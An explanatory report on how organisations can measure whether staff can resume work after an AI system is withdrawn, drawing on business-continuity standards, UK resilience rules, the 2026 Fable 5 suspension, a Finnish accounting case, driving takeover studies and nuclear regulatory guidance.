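# Measuring whether people have successfully taken a function back from an AI system

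## Recovery objectives and what changes when people replace the machine

An organisation that hands work to an AI system may need people to do that work again if the system fails, its supplier discontinues it, or managers stop trusting its results. To find out whether staff would manage, the organisation has to remove the system for a while and observe what happens, because a written plan cannot settle the question. A withdrawal drill is a planned exercise in which the organisation switches off or excludes the AI system and people run the work.

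Most of the measures that such a drill needs already exist. Some come from business continuity, the discipline of keeping an organisation's products and services going through interruptions, and others from the operational resilience rules that British financial regulators brought into force in 2022. These measures were designed for power cuts, cyber-attacks and broken computer systems, where the broken system was generally expected to return, so they need some adapting to fit a case where people replace the machine.

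### Four terms from business continuity

Continuity planners usually start with a business impact analysis, a study of how the damage from an interruption grows over time. The vocabulary for it comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which covers business continuity management in ISO 22301 and defines the terms in a companion standard, ISO 22300. Four definitions in the current edition of ISO 22300, *Security and resilience* (2025), matter here, and a payroll office whose software has failed can illustrate them all.

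The *maximum tolerable period of disruption* (MTPD) is how long an interruption can last before its harm becomes unacceptable. If employees start missing rent payments once their wages are three days late, the payroll office has an MTPD of three days.

The *minimum business continuity objective* (MBCO) is the lowest level of products or services that the organisation finds acceptable. The University of Oxford's *Business Continuity* glossary keeps an earlier wording that adds "during a disruption", which is a useful qualifier because few organisations would normally accept the minimum. A plainer name is *minimum service level*, meaning the lowest volume and quality of output that is acceptable during a disruption. The payroll office might decide that it must pay everyone's basic salary correctly but that overtime can wait.

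The *recovery time objective* (RTO) is the target time within which an interrupted activity must be running again. ISO places it within the MTPD and ties it to a specified minimum capacity, so an activity can meet its RTO before it is fully back to normal. The payroll office might aim to pay basic salaries again within one day, leaving two more days before the harm becomes unacceptable.

ISO defines the *recovery point objective* (RPO) as the point to which an organisation restores the data that an activity needs to resume. In practice, it is the most data the organisation can tolerate losing, measured as time before the interruption. If the payroll office can tolerate re-entering at most four hours of timesheets, its RPO is four hours, and it must back up its data at least every four hours.

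The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives federal agencies a similar set of terms, with one important difference. It applies the RTO to a "system resource", such as a server, and the outer limit, which it calls the maximum tolerable downtime, to the business process that the server supports. In the guide's example, four office processes can tolerate between 30 and 72 hours of downtime, while the servers and desktop computers behind them have RTOs of between 12 and 36 hours. The RTO normally has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime because that limit also includes the time needed to process work that piled up during the outage. The RPO is not part of this calculation because it concerns how much data a process can lose.

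ISO's definition, by contrast, refers to resuming *activities* and leaves open who or what performs them. This makes it more useful for a withdrawal drill, because an RTO for deciding claims has the same meaning whether a machine or a clerk decides them, whereas an RTO for a server is meaningless if the organisation is keeping the server off on purpose.

### Impact tolerance

British regulators have added a further term, "impact tolerances". The Bank of England discussion paper *Building the UK financial sector's operational resilience* (2018) proposed that financial firms set these for their most important services. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, now requires firms to set one for each important service and defines it as the maximum tolerable level of disruption to that service. Firms must always state it as a length of time, often with other measures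 alongside, and their boards must approve it. When setting it, firms must assume that a disruption will occur, regardless of its cause or likelihood.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) includes harm to customers in its definition of *impact tolerance*. Its glossary sets the limit at the point where further disruption "could cause intolerable harm to any one or more of the firm's clients" or could put financial markets at risk. *Building operational resilience*, the policy statement that accompanied the FCA's rules, describes intolerable harm as harm from which consumers cannot easily recover, something much more severe than inconvenience. It also gives examples of hypothetical firms. An electronic wallet provider sets a tolerance of two hours because some customers pay their bills from the wallet and have no card or other way to reach their money. A motor insurer allows its claims handling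 to be down for two days.

An impact tolerance applies to a service as its users receive it, while an RTO is a target for something that supports the service. According to the PRA, a firm sets its tolerance and then works out what it needs from its people, processes, technology, facilities and information. Those requirements may include an RTO or an RPO. The Bank of England describes an RTO as a desired outcome that a firm expects to achieve with high probability. An impact tolerance is an upper limit that a firm should breach only in the most extreme scenarios.

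The Bank of England's own payment system, CHAPS, could meet either its tolerance or its recovery target while missing the other. CHAPS carries high-value payments between banks, and the Bank's tolerance is that every payment should settle by the end of the operating day, even in extreme circumstances. The international principles the Bank follows also set a recovery target of resuming operations within two hours of a disruption. If the system failed late in the afternoon and returned after ninety minutes, too late to clear the queue, the Bank would meet the recovery target but breach the tolerance. A four-hour failure in the morning would miss the target, but every payment might still settle by evening.

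The MTPD is closer to an impact tolerance, because it too sets a limit rather than a target. Some firms that answered the FCA's consultation asked it to clarify how impact tolerances differ from business impact analysis. The main difference seems to be whose harm counts. ISO defines business impact analysis in terms of the effect on the organisation, whereas the FCA looks first at the client. The PRA sits somewhere between them, because it considers the soundness of the firm, the protection of insurance policyholders and the stability of the financial system. The FCA's version is the natural choice for a public office that pays benefits, because the office will survive a month of delays but some claimants may not be able to pay for food.

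### When the machine stays off

Ordinary recovery has a clear end point, when the server has restarted and staff have checked the data and cleared the backlog. If people kept things going by hand in the meantime, their work was temporary, so nobody needs to ask how long they could have kept it up.

A withdrawal drill tests whether people can do the machine's work while it stays off, at least until measurement ends. This changes what the familiar measures have to capture. A team can get through an afternoon on notes and goodwill by putting difficult cases aside, but over two weeks it has to deal with them. Speed of restarting still matters, but so do the pace people can sustain afterwards and the quality of what they produce. Restored data is of little use if only the AI system could make sense of it. Existing frameworks can accommodate these changes. The PRA already lists people among the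 resources that a service depends on, so an organisation can treat its staff as the resource whose readiness is in doubt.

The same question bears on how much authority an organisation can safely give an AI system. A right to revoke that authority is of little use if nobody can do the work afterwards, because whoever holds the right will hesitate to use it.

### Current guidance on AI agents

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on its own. Guidance on what to do when agents fail has multiplied during 2026. Most of it treats manual work as a stopgap and measures how well an organisation restores the AI.

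Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers some of the most detailed advice. Its *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* has firms define an RTO for each way their agents can fail and compare actual recovery times with it. These times measure the recovery of the agent itself. If a tool breaks, the agent tries another tool with the same capability, then falls back on a reduced service, and only then hands the matter to a person. If the agent's language model becomes unavailable, a different model takes over. The maturity scale in AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* has self-healing agents at its top level, although that level also includes continuous checks on whether people are ready to step in.

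AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends runbooks, written step-by-step instructions for an emergency. Each one should cover the conditions that trigger it, the manual steps with their expected completion times, and the criteria for returning to automated operation. Staff should talk through the steps every quarter and carry them out in full twice a year. AWS also warns against procedures that only one or two people know how to follow, and against keeping the instructions on a system that depends on the failed agents. All of this would help in a withdrawal drill, but the stated purpose is to turn a complete failure into "a brief manual period", and the full rehearsals take place in a test environment with no real customers waiting. The advice includes no measure of how many cases a day the staff can finish, how many they get wrong, or how many days they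 can keep it up.

Public bodies have tended to frame this the same way. *Statement 33* of the Australian government's standard for AI requires agencies to plan so that critical systems "remain operational during disruptions", and the plans it lists are for disaster recovery, backup and restoration, and monitoring.

More recent publications treat the recovery of an AI system as more than its return to service. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, argues that a system has not recovered until someone has validated its behaviour. Leach, who is chief strategy officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, would have firms set separate objectives for restoring the service and restoring trust in it. Bryan Zhang's foreword to DFSA's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) similarly describes the goal as "trusted recovery", which includes confidence in the data and the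 transaction records. The Dubai financial regulator published that paper for discussion, not as a statement of its policy, and worked on it with a Cambridge initiative that Zhang co-created. Saúl Varela, a resilience adviser, goes further in Risk and Resilience Hub's *What Your BIA Misses When AI Is in the Critical Path* (2026), arguing that AI makes the RTO meaningless because a firm can meet it with a model that no longer behaves as it did before. Varela proposes recording each AI system's "last known trusted state" as a further recovery objective.

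These improvements mostly raise the standard for letting the AI back in, but two points concern the people who take over. Varela observes that an AI system may have been producing bad results for days before anyone notices, in which case those people inherit its errors. Leach suggests that boards ask what would happen if the firm paused its most important agent tomorrow, which is nearly the question a withdrawal drill answers. But Leach's proposed measure, the percentage of critical agents with tested fallback procedures, shows that a test took place and not how well the people did.

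The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, comes closer in its wording. Its framework for examiners (OCC, 2026) describes resilience as the ability to detect, contain and recover from failures of AI agents "while continuing critical business processes". This treats recovering the agent and continuing the work as separate, and a bank could in principle manage the second without the first.

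### A benefits office as an example

An invented case shows how the measures behave. A benefits office receives 1,000 claims each eight-hour working day, and AI agents decide all of them. The office then withdraws the AI for ten working days and has people decide the claims instead. They decide none on the first day, 300 on the second, 600 on the third, and 900 a day from the fourth day onwards.

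| Working day | Claims arriving | Claims decided by people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 600 |
| 4 to 10 | 1,000 a day | 900 a day |

Before the drill the office fixed three pass marks, a pass mark being a threshold that a measured result must meet:

- People make their first decision by the start of day 2.
- No claim waits more than five working days.
- At most 6% of decisions are wrong.

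The deadline for the first decision works like an RTO because it sets a target time for resuming an interrupted activity. The limit on waiting resembles an impact tolerance because it is based on the claimant's experience rather than the office's internal operations. The limit on errors supplies the quality half of a minimum service level. Without it, staff could meet the deadline and the waiting limit by approving every claim unread. The PRA guards against a similar problem by treating a service that keeps running with insufficient integrity as outside its impact tolerance.

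## Defining the function and what counts as having it back

A *function* is a piece of work with an identifiable result for someone, such as deciding benefit claims. An organisation has *reclaimed* a function when people run it without the withdrawn AI, at or above a stated minimum service level, for a stated length of time. Before measuring this with a drill, the organisation has to settle where the function begins and ends, which tools people may use, who has the power to decide, and the minimum service level.

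### Why the definitions change the result

Whether and when people at the benefits office took the function back depends on the minimum service level. If the minimum is 300 decisions a day, they had the function running on day 2. If it is 900, they took until day 4, and if it is 1,000, they never managed it. The staff did the same work in every case, so an office that sets its minimum after seeing the daily figures can largely choose its result.

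The boundaries of the function matter for a similar reason. Deciding a claim could begin when the form arrives or only when a complete file reaches an officer, and it could end with the decision or with the payment. *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?* (Galletti and Goldman, MIT) points out that banks often use AI to filter, score or rank large volumes of cases before staff see any of them, and that banks have cut back older manual routes. A bank that starts its drill with cases the AI has already sorted tests only the work its staff were already doing. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it gave its officers files that the AI had already checked for missing documents.

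After withdrawing an AI system, an organisation can still let staff use other software. Databases and calculators are unproblematic, but many ordinary office tools now contain some AI, so the organisation needs a rule for them. One workable rule is to exclude any tool whose output amounts to a proposed decision. This would allow machine translation of a claimant's letter, since the officer still has to decide the claim, but exclude a chatbot that does most of the deciding by reading the file and recommending refusal. The organisation should also check that none of the permitted tools runs on the withdrawn model.

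The AI's earlier judgements may also still be in the files. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026), a paper about what AI systems leave behind in organisations after they are withdrawn, suggests asking whether current records still contain classifications the system produced. If every claimant's file contains a risk score the AI assigned last month, an officer who consults the score is still relying on the AI.

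Staff need both legal authority and computer permissions to decide a claim. If only a few managers are authorized to refuse claims, temporary staff can prepare files but cannot finish them. An office that has run on AI agents for some time may find that the agents' accounts can issue payments but most of its officers' accounts no longer can. It has to correct this before the drill or include the time spent correcting it in the result.

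### Four outcomes that people confuse

Managers who say they could take a function back may mean any of four outcomes, only one of which meets the definition.

| Outcome | Who does the work | Who decides | Reclaimed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation stops the AI | Nobody | Nobody | No |
| Another AI takes over | An AI system | An AI system | No |
| People approve what an AI proposes | An AI system | People, at least formally | No |
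| People do and decide the work themselves | People | People | Yes, if they meet the minimum service level for the stated time |

The weaker outcomes are sometimes good enough. Stopping the AI is adequate when it is causing harm and a delay would do little damage. If the benefits office found its agents paying the wrong amounts, it could stop them for an afternoon without much damage, but not for a month, because its own limit on how long a claim can wait is five working days.

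Having a second AI ready is a sensible precaution against trouble with one supplier, such as bankruptcy, a long outage or a steep price rise. It is less useful if the organisation no longer trusts AI decisions for this kind of work, or if both models are likely to make the same mistakes.

Human approval may be enough where the aim is to have an accountable person behind each decision, provided the reviewers have the time and information to disagree. Approval is poor evidence that they could make the decisions on their own, because checking an answer is a different task from working one out.

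### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 many organisations lost an AI system with almost no warning. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company disabled them for every customer to comply. According to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, the Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

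Anthropic's other models kept running throughout, so a substitute was easy to find. On the evening of the order, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) was running a script that called Fable 5 about once a minute. At 9:59 the call failed with an error message that listed an older model, Opus 4.8, as the replacement. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, but left the other Anthropic models available.

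The broadest evidence of what users did comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. The blog post *Quantitative Analysis: Fable 5 Banned for 18 Days* (2026) compares OpenRouter's weekly traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models process. It reports that total traffic rose from about 29 trillion tokens in the week of the order to about 32 trillion in each of the next two weeks. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% to 17.6%, and the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached 6.7%. The post reports that GLM started from zero, but its own daily figures show modest use of an older GLM model in early June.

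The withdrawal probably explains only part of this shift. Z.ai released a much cheaper model on 16 June, during the suspension, and some developers would have tried it anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that same day that Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter. Anthropic's share had been only 19.1% in the week before Fable 5 came out, so some of the later fall may just be the end of a surge of interest in a new product.

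Total traffic is more informative here than the shares. It did not fall, so OpenRouter's users as a group kept using AI. Anyone who went back to doing the work by hand would appear in these figures only as missing traffic, which growth elsewhere would have hidden.

In Kondratiuk's *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, a developer describes testing a backup the next morning by running an important daily workflow on another company's model. The workflow breaks specifications into engineering tasks. The old instructions produced vague output and took twenty minutes to rewrite. More worryingly, a step that should have fetched live data did nothing and raised no error, so the output looked plausible but rested on stale data. This is one person's rehearsal with one workflow and may not be typical, but it shows that a step can be lost unnoticed even when one AI replaces another.

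Some security work may have stopped. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) quotes Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, as saying that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that the halt would cut this experimentation short. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government asking it to lift the ban. They complained that the best models were gone, but they had an obvious interest in getting them back, and their complaint does not show how well their staff managed without them.

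The evidence mostly shows another AI taking over, with perhaps some work stopping altogether. Very little of it shows people reclaiming functions. Fable 5 was a poor test of that because customers had had it for only three days. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research firm Forrester's judgement that businesses had not yet built it deeply into their work. A company that switched to Opus 4.8 was often returning to what it had used the week before. It learned that it could replace a model, but it would have faced a much harder problem if the order had covered every AI system it used.

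### The Finnish accounting case

A Finnish company faced that harder problem, although the software it gave up was much simpler than a modern AI agent. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the company, an IT and accounting services firm with almost 1,000 employees, under the pseudonym AccComp. Its work included accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery.

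A company normally spreads the cost of a fixed asset over several years, and the share it counts each year is called depreciation. Under Finnish rules, the depreciation in a company's accounts can differ from the depreciation in its tax return. Someone has to keep track of the difference, or it grows from year to year and becomes hard to trace. At AccComp, the accountants entered the details of each asset into specialised software, which calculated both sets of figures, filled in the tax forms, and prepared explanations for cases that the tax office was likely to query.

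In 2015 management replaced this software, along with the main accounting system, with a single general system that did not automate fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the calculations in spreadsheets. The 2018 paper reports that the software was used for over a decade. The follow-up paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

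For the first paper, the researchers held 18 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and April 2017. Thirteen were general conversations about automation with AccComp staff, and two were with the software's supplier. The other three were with the only employees the researchers could find who had used both the old and new systems, and most of the paper's account of the changeover depends on their memories. The follow-up brought the total to 25, partly by interviewing key employees again in 2020. It covers the same firm in more detail, so it does not count as a second, independent case.

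Before the change, the accountants had a chance to say which features they wanted in the new system, but they could not give a complete list. One said, "You do not always realize what the old system did automatically". Another recalled that the planners had left out what they considered a "luxury feature". This feature allocated the depreciation differences to the assets. The old software had always done this by itself, and once it was gone, nobody did it.

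The two papers differ somewhat on how long the omission lasted. According to the 2018 paper, the differences went unallocated for two years, though the first signs appeared after several months and one accountant remembered noticing "only after a year". In the 2023 paper, clients and the tax agency began asking about mismatched balance sheets some months after the change. Such discrepancies are unsurprising in recollections, and in both accounts the problem went unnoticed for months. If the later account is right, outsiders alerted the accountants to the problem.

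During those months AccComp could easily have believed it had the function back. Its own accountants had the authority to do the work and were doing it, and the accounts were going out. A drill that counted finished reports would have recorded a success, because nobody had listed the missing step.

Fixing the problem took much longer. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping its knowledge of fixed assets up to date, and that person left soon after the decision to drop the software. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the software's supplier, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. Meanwhile, the accountants studied the tax rules and the old software's manual. They copied the software's tax form into a spreadsheet, looked up old clients' figures in a copy of the program that still opened offline, and tried to work out how the program had calculated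 them. They also wrote their own manuals and attended outside training, which managers now made compulsory.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the skills of AccComp staff were clearly improving by the middle of 2017, about two years after the change. They relied on interviews and did not measure speed or errors, so nobody can say exactly when AccComp met a particular minimum service level. At least one accountant was learning rather than relearning, because she had never done the work without the software. Staff could also reconstruct some of the old program's steps because it followed fixed rules. This would probably have been harder with a language model, which may handle two similar cases differently.

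The case also illustrates the weakness of human approval, because years of approving the software's output had not kept the accountants able to do the work. While the software was running, they were legally responsible for the reports, so the decisions were formally theirs. In practice, they sent the reports to the tax agency without examining them further. When the agency asked questions, one accountant copied the software's suggested answers into the reply.

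### Building the list from records

AccComp consulted the right people, but they could not describe a step they had never seen. Any list of tasks that staff write from memory will have this weakness, which is likely to get worse the longer a system has worked without trouble. The organisation therefore needs a source that does not depend on memory, most obviously the system's own logs and outputs.

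Frimpong proposes a protocol for withdrawing an AI system that starts by preserving such records, including an archive of outputs, decision logs and a timeline connecting decisions to later actions. It then compares what the system was designed to do with what people actually used it for, and the written procedures from before and after the withdrawal. The paper illustrates its argument with two past cases and has no trial of the protocol to report. Still, an organisation can collect the same records while the AI is running and use them to build a list of tasks before a drill:

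1. Gather logs and outputs covering a long enough period to include rare work. For a function with annual tasks, that means at least a year.
2. List everything that leaves the system, such as letters, payments, changes to records and messages to other systems.
3. List every kind of action in the logs, including those with no visible result, such as a check that almost every case passes.
4. Have staff write their own list separately, then compare the two. Anything that appears only in the records is a hidden task.
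5. Ask the people who receive the results what they depend on. AccComp's clients and the tax agency noticed the missing work once it affected them, and might have been able to describe it beforehand.
6. Have people redo a sample of past cases using only the list, and compare each figure and entry with the original.
7. Decide whether people will do each task, ordinary software will do it, or the organisation will drop it. Someone who understands the task should approve any decision to drop it.

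Redoing past cases takes the most work of these steps and is probably the most valuable. AccComp's accountants compared their own calculations with the old software's results only after the change. If they had done so beforehand, they would have had a good chance of spotting the unallocated differences.

Logs also have gaps. An AI agent might move a claim up the queue because the claimant's letter mentions an eviction, while the log records only the new position. People who redo the case may find that something happened, but they will then have to work out why.

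The list should also describe the work as it is now, because the function may have grown since the AI arrived. Frimpong suggests asking whether staff could still perform "the pre-AI task" competently. This is a reasonable test of lost skill, but staff who pass it may still leave some of today's work undone.

### The benefits office's hidden tasks

Suppose the benefits office asks its officers what deciding a claim involves. They answer that someone reads the form, checks the evidence, applies the rules, makes a decision and writes to the claimant. A year of logs and outputs reveals four more tasks.

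| Trace in the records | Hidden task | What happens if nobody does it |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder letters to some claimants | Asking for missing documents | Claims stall within days |
| Searches for matching names and bank accounts | Checking for duplicate claims | The office pays some people twice |
| A future date on each temporary award | Scheduling a review | Payments continue after entitlement ends |
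| A daily file sent to the housing department | Reporting decisions that affect help with rent | Some tenants' rent support arrives late |

A ten-day drill would probably expose the missing reminders, because incomplete claims would soon pile up. It would not expose the missing review dates if the first reviews were not due for six months. Officers could forget to set any review dates and still make their first decision on time, keep every claim within the five-day limit and, if the office checked only whether each award was correct on the day, keep wrong decisions under 6%. The office therefore has to identify the task of setting review dates from its records before the drill.

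The office can now use the list to write its definition. The function begins when a claim arrives. It ends when the claimant has the decision, any payment has been sent, the review date is set, and the report has gone to the housing department. Officers may use the case database, the benefits calculator and standard letters. They may not use any tool that recommends a decision, or any risk scores left over from the AI. Named officers have both the legal authority and the computer permissions to approve or refuse claims.

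The definition also affects how the office counts decisions. The 900 decisions a day in its drill should include only claims on which officers also completed the hidden tasks. Otherwise the count will be higher for an officer who skips the duplicate check and the review date than for a colleague who does the whole job.

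## Time to resume

*Time to resume* is the measured time from an AI system's withdrawal until people steadily deliver the minimum service level. Much of it can pass before anyone starts the work. At the benefits office, someone has to notice that the AI has stopped and order a takeover. Officers then have to leave other duties, get into the system and find out which claims are open. An organisation that records only the total time can't tell which stage caused a delay.

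### The stages of a takeover

Suppose the benefits office gives its claims staff no warning of the drill. The organisers switch off the AI at 9 am, the start of an eight-hour day, and note when each stage ends. A log that fits the office's daily figures might look like this:

| Stage | The stage ends when | Working hours since switch-off |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing or being told | A claims supervisor knows the AI is off | 0.5 |
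| Deciding to take over | A manager with the authority orders a takeover | 1.5 |
| Assembling staff | Enough trained officers are free of other duties | 3.5 |
| Getting access and permissions | Those officers can approve and refuse claims in the system | 6.5 |
| Understanding the current situation | They know which claims are open and how far each has got | 8 |
| First output | An officer completes a decision | 8 (start of day 2) |
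| First correct output | An officer completes a decision that a later check finds correct | Unknown until someone checks |
| Steady output | Officers begin a sustained run at the minimum service level | 24 (start of day 4) |

The last row takes 900 decisions a day as the minimum.

Most of these events leave a record, such as a login, a closed IT request or a timestamp on a decision, so the organisers don't have to rely on memory. They should record clock times rather than estimate how long each stage took, because stages can overlap. If the IT team had restored permissions while managers were still freeing officers from other work, speeding up the IT team would not have made the first decision any earlier. In this log the stages ran one after another, and the longest delay before the first decision was the three hours spent on permissions.

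The time taken to decide to take over has its own row because a manager who expects the AI back within the hour has a good reason to wait. That wait is easy to mistake for slow work by the staff unless somebody records when they were told to take over.

The office can date its first correct output only after a reviewer has checked the early decisions. The check should cover the hidden tasks too. If the reviewer checks only a sample, the date is an estimate.

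The office needs to define steady output beforehand. If the rule were five consecutive days of 900 or more decisions, the run would begin on day 4 and the office could confirm it at the end of day 8. The time to resume would still be 24 working hours, because it is measured to the start of the run. If the drill had ended on day 4, the office could not have distinguished a lasting recovery from one good day. Officers may also have reached the necessary pace, about 113 decisions an hour, sometime during day 3, but only hourly counts would show this.

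### Where the clock starts and stops

The benefits office could truthfully report several different times from the same log. Its officers made their first decision 8 working hours after the AI was turned off, which was 6.5 hours after the manager's order and only 1.5 hours after they had working permissions. They needed 24 working hours to reach a steady 900 decisions a day. If the drill began on a Thursday, the weekend would extend claimants' wait for that steady service to five calendar days.

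The relevant figure for whether people have the function back is 24 hours, reported with the stage times to show where those hours went. The time to the first decision is less suitable. That decision proves that the whole chain from login to payment works, but one officer can make it while everyone else is still waiting for a password. Most of the claims that arrived on day 2 went undecided.

The choice of starting point matters most when the AI makes errors rather than stops working. Staff will soon notice that no decisions are appearing, but errors can go unnoticed for months, as they did at AccComp, the Finnish accounting firm. In that case, claimants would have suffered from the first bad decision, well before the AI was switched off. A drill that begins by switching off a working AI does not test how quickly staff notice errors. The office has to test that separately, for instance by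 planting known errors in a copy of its records and timing how long reviewers take to find them.

### What advance notice removes

If the office had announced the drill a week ahead, nobody would have needed to notice or decide anything at 9 am. Managers would have cleared the officers' diaries, and the IT team would probably have fixed the permissions on the Friday before. That would have removed the first 6.5 hours of the log. The officers would have spent 1.5 hours reading the open claims and made their first decision at 10:30 on day 1, so the office would have reported a time to resume of 1.5 hours instead of 8.

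A week's notice of a drill has less effect on how quickly staff get from 300 decisions a day to 900, unless they use the week to practise. Notice can also hide a fault, because an IT team that repairs broken permissions before the drill has no reason to record that they were broken.

An announced drill is a fair test of a withdrawal that the office has time to prepare for, as when a supplier gives months of warning before it retires a model. It is a poor test of an overnight loss like that of Fable 5.

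An unannounced drill makes real claimants wait while staff look for their passwords. One compromise is to announce the fortnight but not the day. Another is to test the early stages on their own. The organisers send an alert at a random moment, time how long it takes until enough officers could approve a claim, and then stand everyone down. The AI keeps deciding claims throughout, so no payments are delayed. The office can add the measured time to the result of an announced drill to estimate roughly how long an unannounced one would take.

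### Evidence from automated driving

The best-measured takeovers are in cars. Researchers have run many experiments in which a car drives itself and then hands control back, usually with a warning called a takeover request. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They collected 520 average takeover times, each measured from the request, or from the hazard itself, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. An earlier review of 25 studies by Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found times from 1.14 to 15 seconds.

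Part of this spread reflects how much time drivers thought they had. The slowest average comes from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. In another experiment, where drivers had to brake at a sudden red stop sign, they took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same studies and found that drivers given more time took 1.35 seconds longer on average. Takeover time therefore measures willingness to hurry as well as ability. The same is probably true in offices, where staff who are told they have until tomorrow may well take that long.

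Researchers also disagree about when a driver has taken over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, describes two definitions. Some experimenters count the takeover as complete when the driver's hands return to the wheel. Others wait for the first deliberate input, typically turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal past a tenth of its travel. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input, partly because the time drivers take to put their hands on the wheel hardly varies between situations. The time an office's staff take to log in would be a similarly uninformative measure.

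A deliberate input may still be a bad one. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers under tight time limits tend to take over quickly but badly. Martens and Zhang (2020), two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, cautioned in their lecture *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis had measured how long drivers took, not how well they drove afterwards.

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) also measured how people drove after they resumed control. Experienced drivers used a motion-based simulator on a virtual motorway, and results were reported for 37 of them. In one drive the automation switched off after every six minutes. In another it switched off whenever the driver looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both, drivers took about ten seconds to resume control. They then made exaggerated steering corrections for another 10 to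 15 seconds, and their steering settled only 35 to 40 seconds after the handover.

The cars held their lane position most steadily during the first ten seconds, when drivers were making few steering corrections. The cars were probably still holding the course the automation had set. Anyone who judged the takeover by those ten seconds would have thought it was going very well. A benefits office could make the same mistake if its officers spent their first morning sending out decisions that the AI had almost finished.

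Merat and colleagues concluded that drivers regained control better when they expected the handover, but their evidence is mixed. Drivers made significantly more of the fine steering corrections after scheduled handovers, though the difference in how much their cars wandered was not statistically significant. The unscheduled handovers also happened only to drivers who were already looking elsewhere, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of surprise from that of looking away. In the meta-analysis, drivers who could anticipate the request responded about half a second sooner, though this rests on five or fewer studies. Drivers were also a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. If that pattern holds in offices, an organisation's second drill will overstate how quickly its staff can resume a function, and so will a first drill that they have rehearsed.

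None of these durations applies to an office. The driver is already in the seat, needs nobody's permission to turn the wheel, and in Merat's experiment had been driving for more than ten years. The benefits office spent 5 of its first 8 hours assembling staff and getting access, steps that the experiments did not include. Benefits officers may also have gone years without deciding a claim. Even for driving, durations measured in simulators do not transfer reliably to roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four car manufacturers reported. This is less than half the average in the meta-analysis, where only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

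The driving research is more useful as a warning about method. People can take control long before they perform well, even at a task they know thoroughly and have practised in the same simulator. An unfamiliar and more complicated task is unlikely to remove that delay.

### Time required and time available in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators have had to decide in advance whether people will be able to take over from automatic systems fast enough. Many reactors have digital systems that shut down or cool the plant automatically, and a hidden design defect could disable several of them at once. *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers this kind of failure, called a common-cause failure. A plant's owner may propose that operators would then do the job by hand, but must convince the NRC that they could.

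The method is in an attachment to the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the plan that NRC staff follow when reviewing reactor designs. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) applies similar reasoning to what operators do outside the control room during a fire. Both are guidance for reviewers rather than binding rules.

The owner begins by estimating the time available and the time required separately. *Time available* depends on the plant and runs from the first cue that operators must act to the moment harm occurs if they have not acted. *Time required* depends on the people and runs from recognising the cue to confirming that the action has worked. To estimate the time required, analysts list the steps in order and time each one, including diagnosis, communication and walking. They may rely only on alarms, displays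 and equipment that would still be working, and if the action needs more people than the minimum crew, they must include the time it takes to call them in.

The fire guide separates actions that are merely *feasible* from those that are *reliable*. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. For it to be reliable, different crews must be able to repeat it dependably under varying conditions. That is the purpose of the margin, which the NRC expresses with a simple condition:

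T₂ + M ≤ T₃

All times are measured from the first indication of trouble. T₂ is the moment when operators have finished and confirmed the result, M is the margin, and T₃ is the moment by which they must have finished.

The margin is extra time for conditions that a demonstration cannot reproduce. In a real fire there may be smoke in the corridor, a stiff valve, a radio that cuts out, or an operator who thinks less clearly in a breathing mask. Under the reactor chapter, an acceptable margin is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. The fire guide describes another approach. In 2004 the NRC convened six experts to judge how much extra time would be enough, because a search for usable data had found none. Their work suggested doubling the demonstrated time, so an action that took 15 minutes in a demonstration would need 30 minutes available. The NRC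 printed this as an illustration and warned against treating it as a general rule. Even in this heavily studied industry, the size of the margin is partly a matter of judgement.

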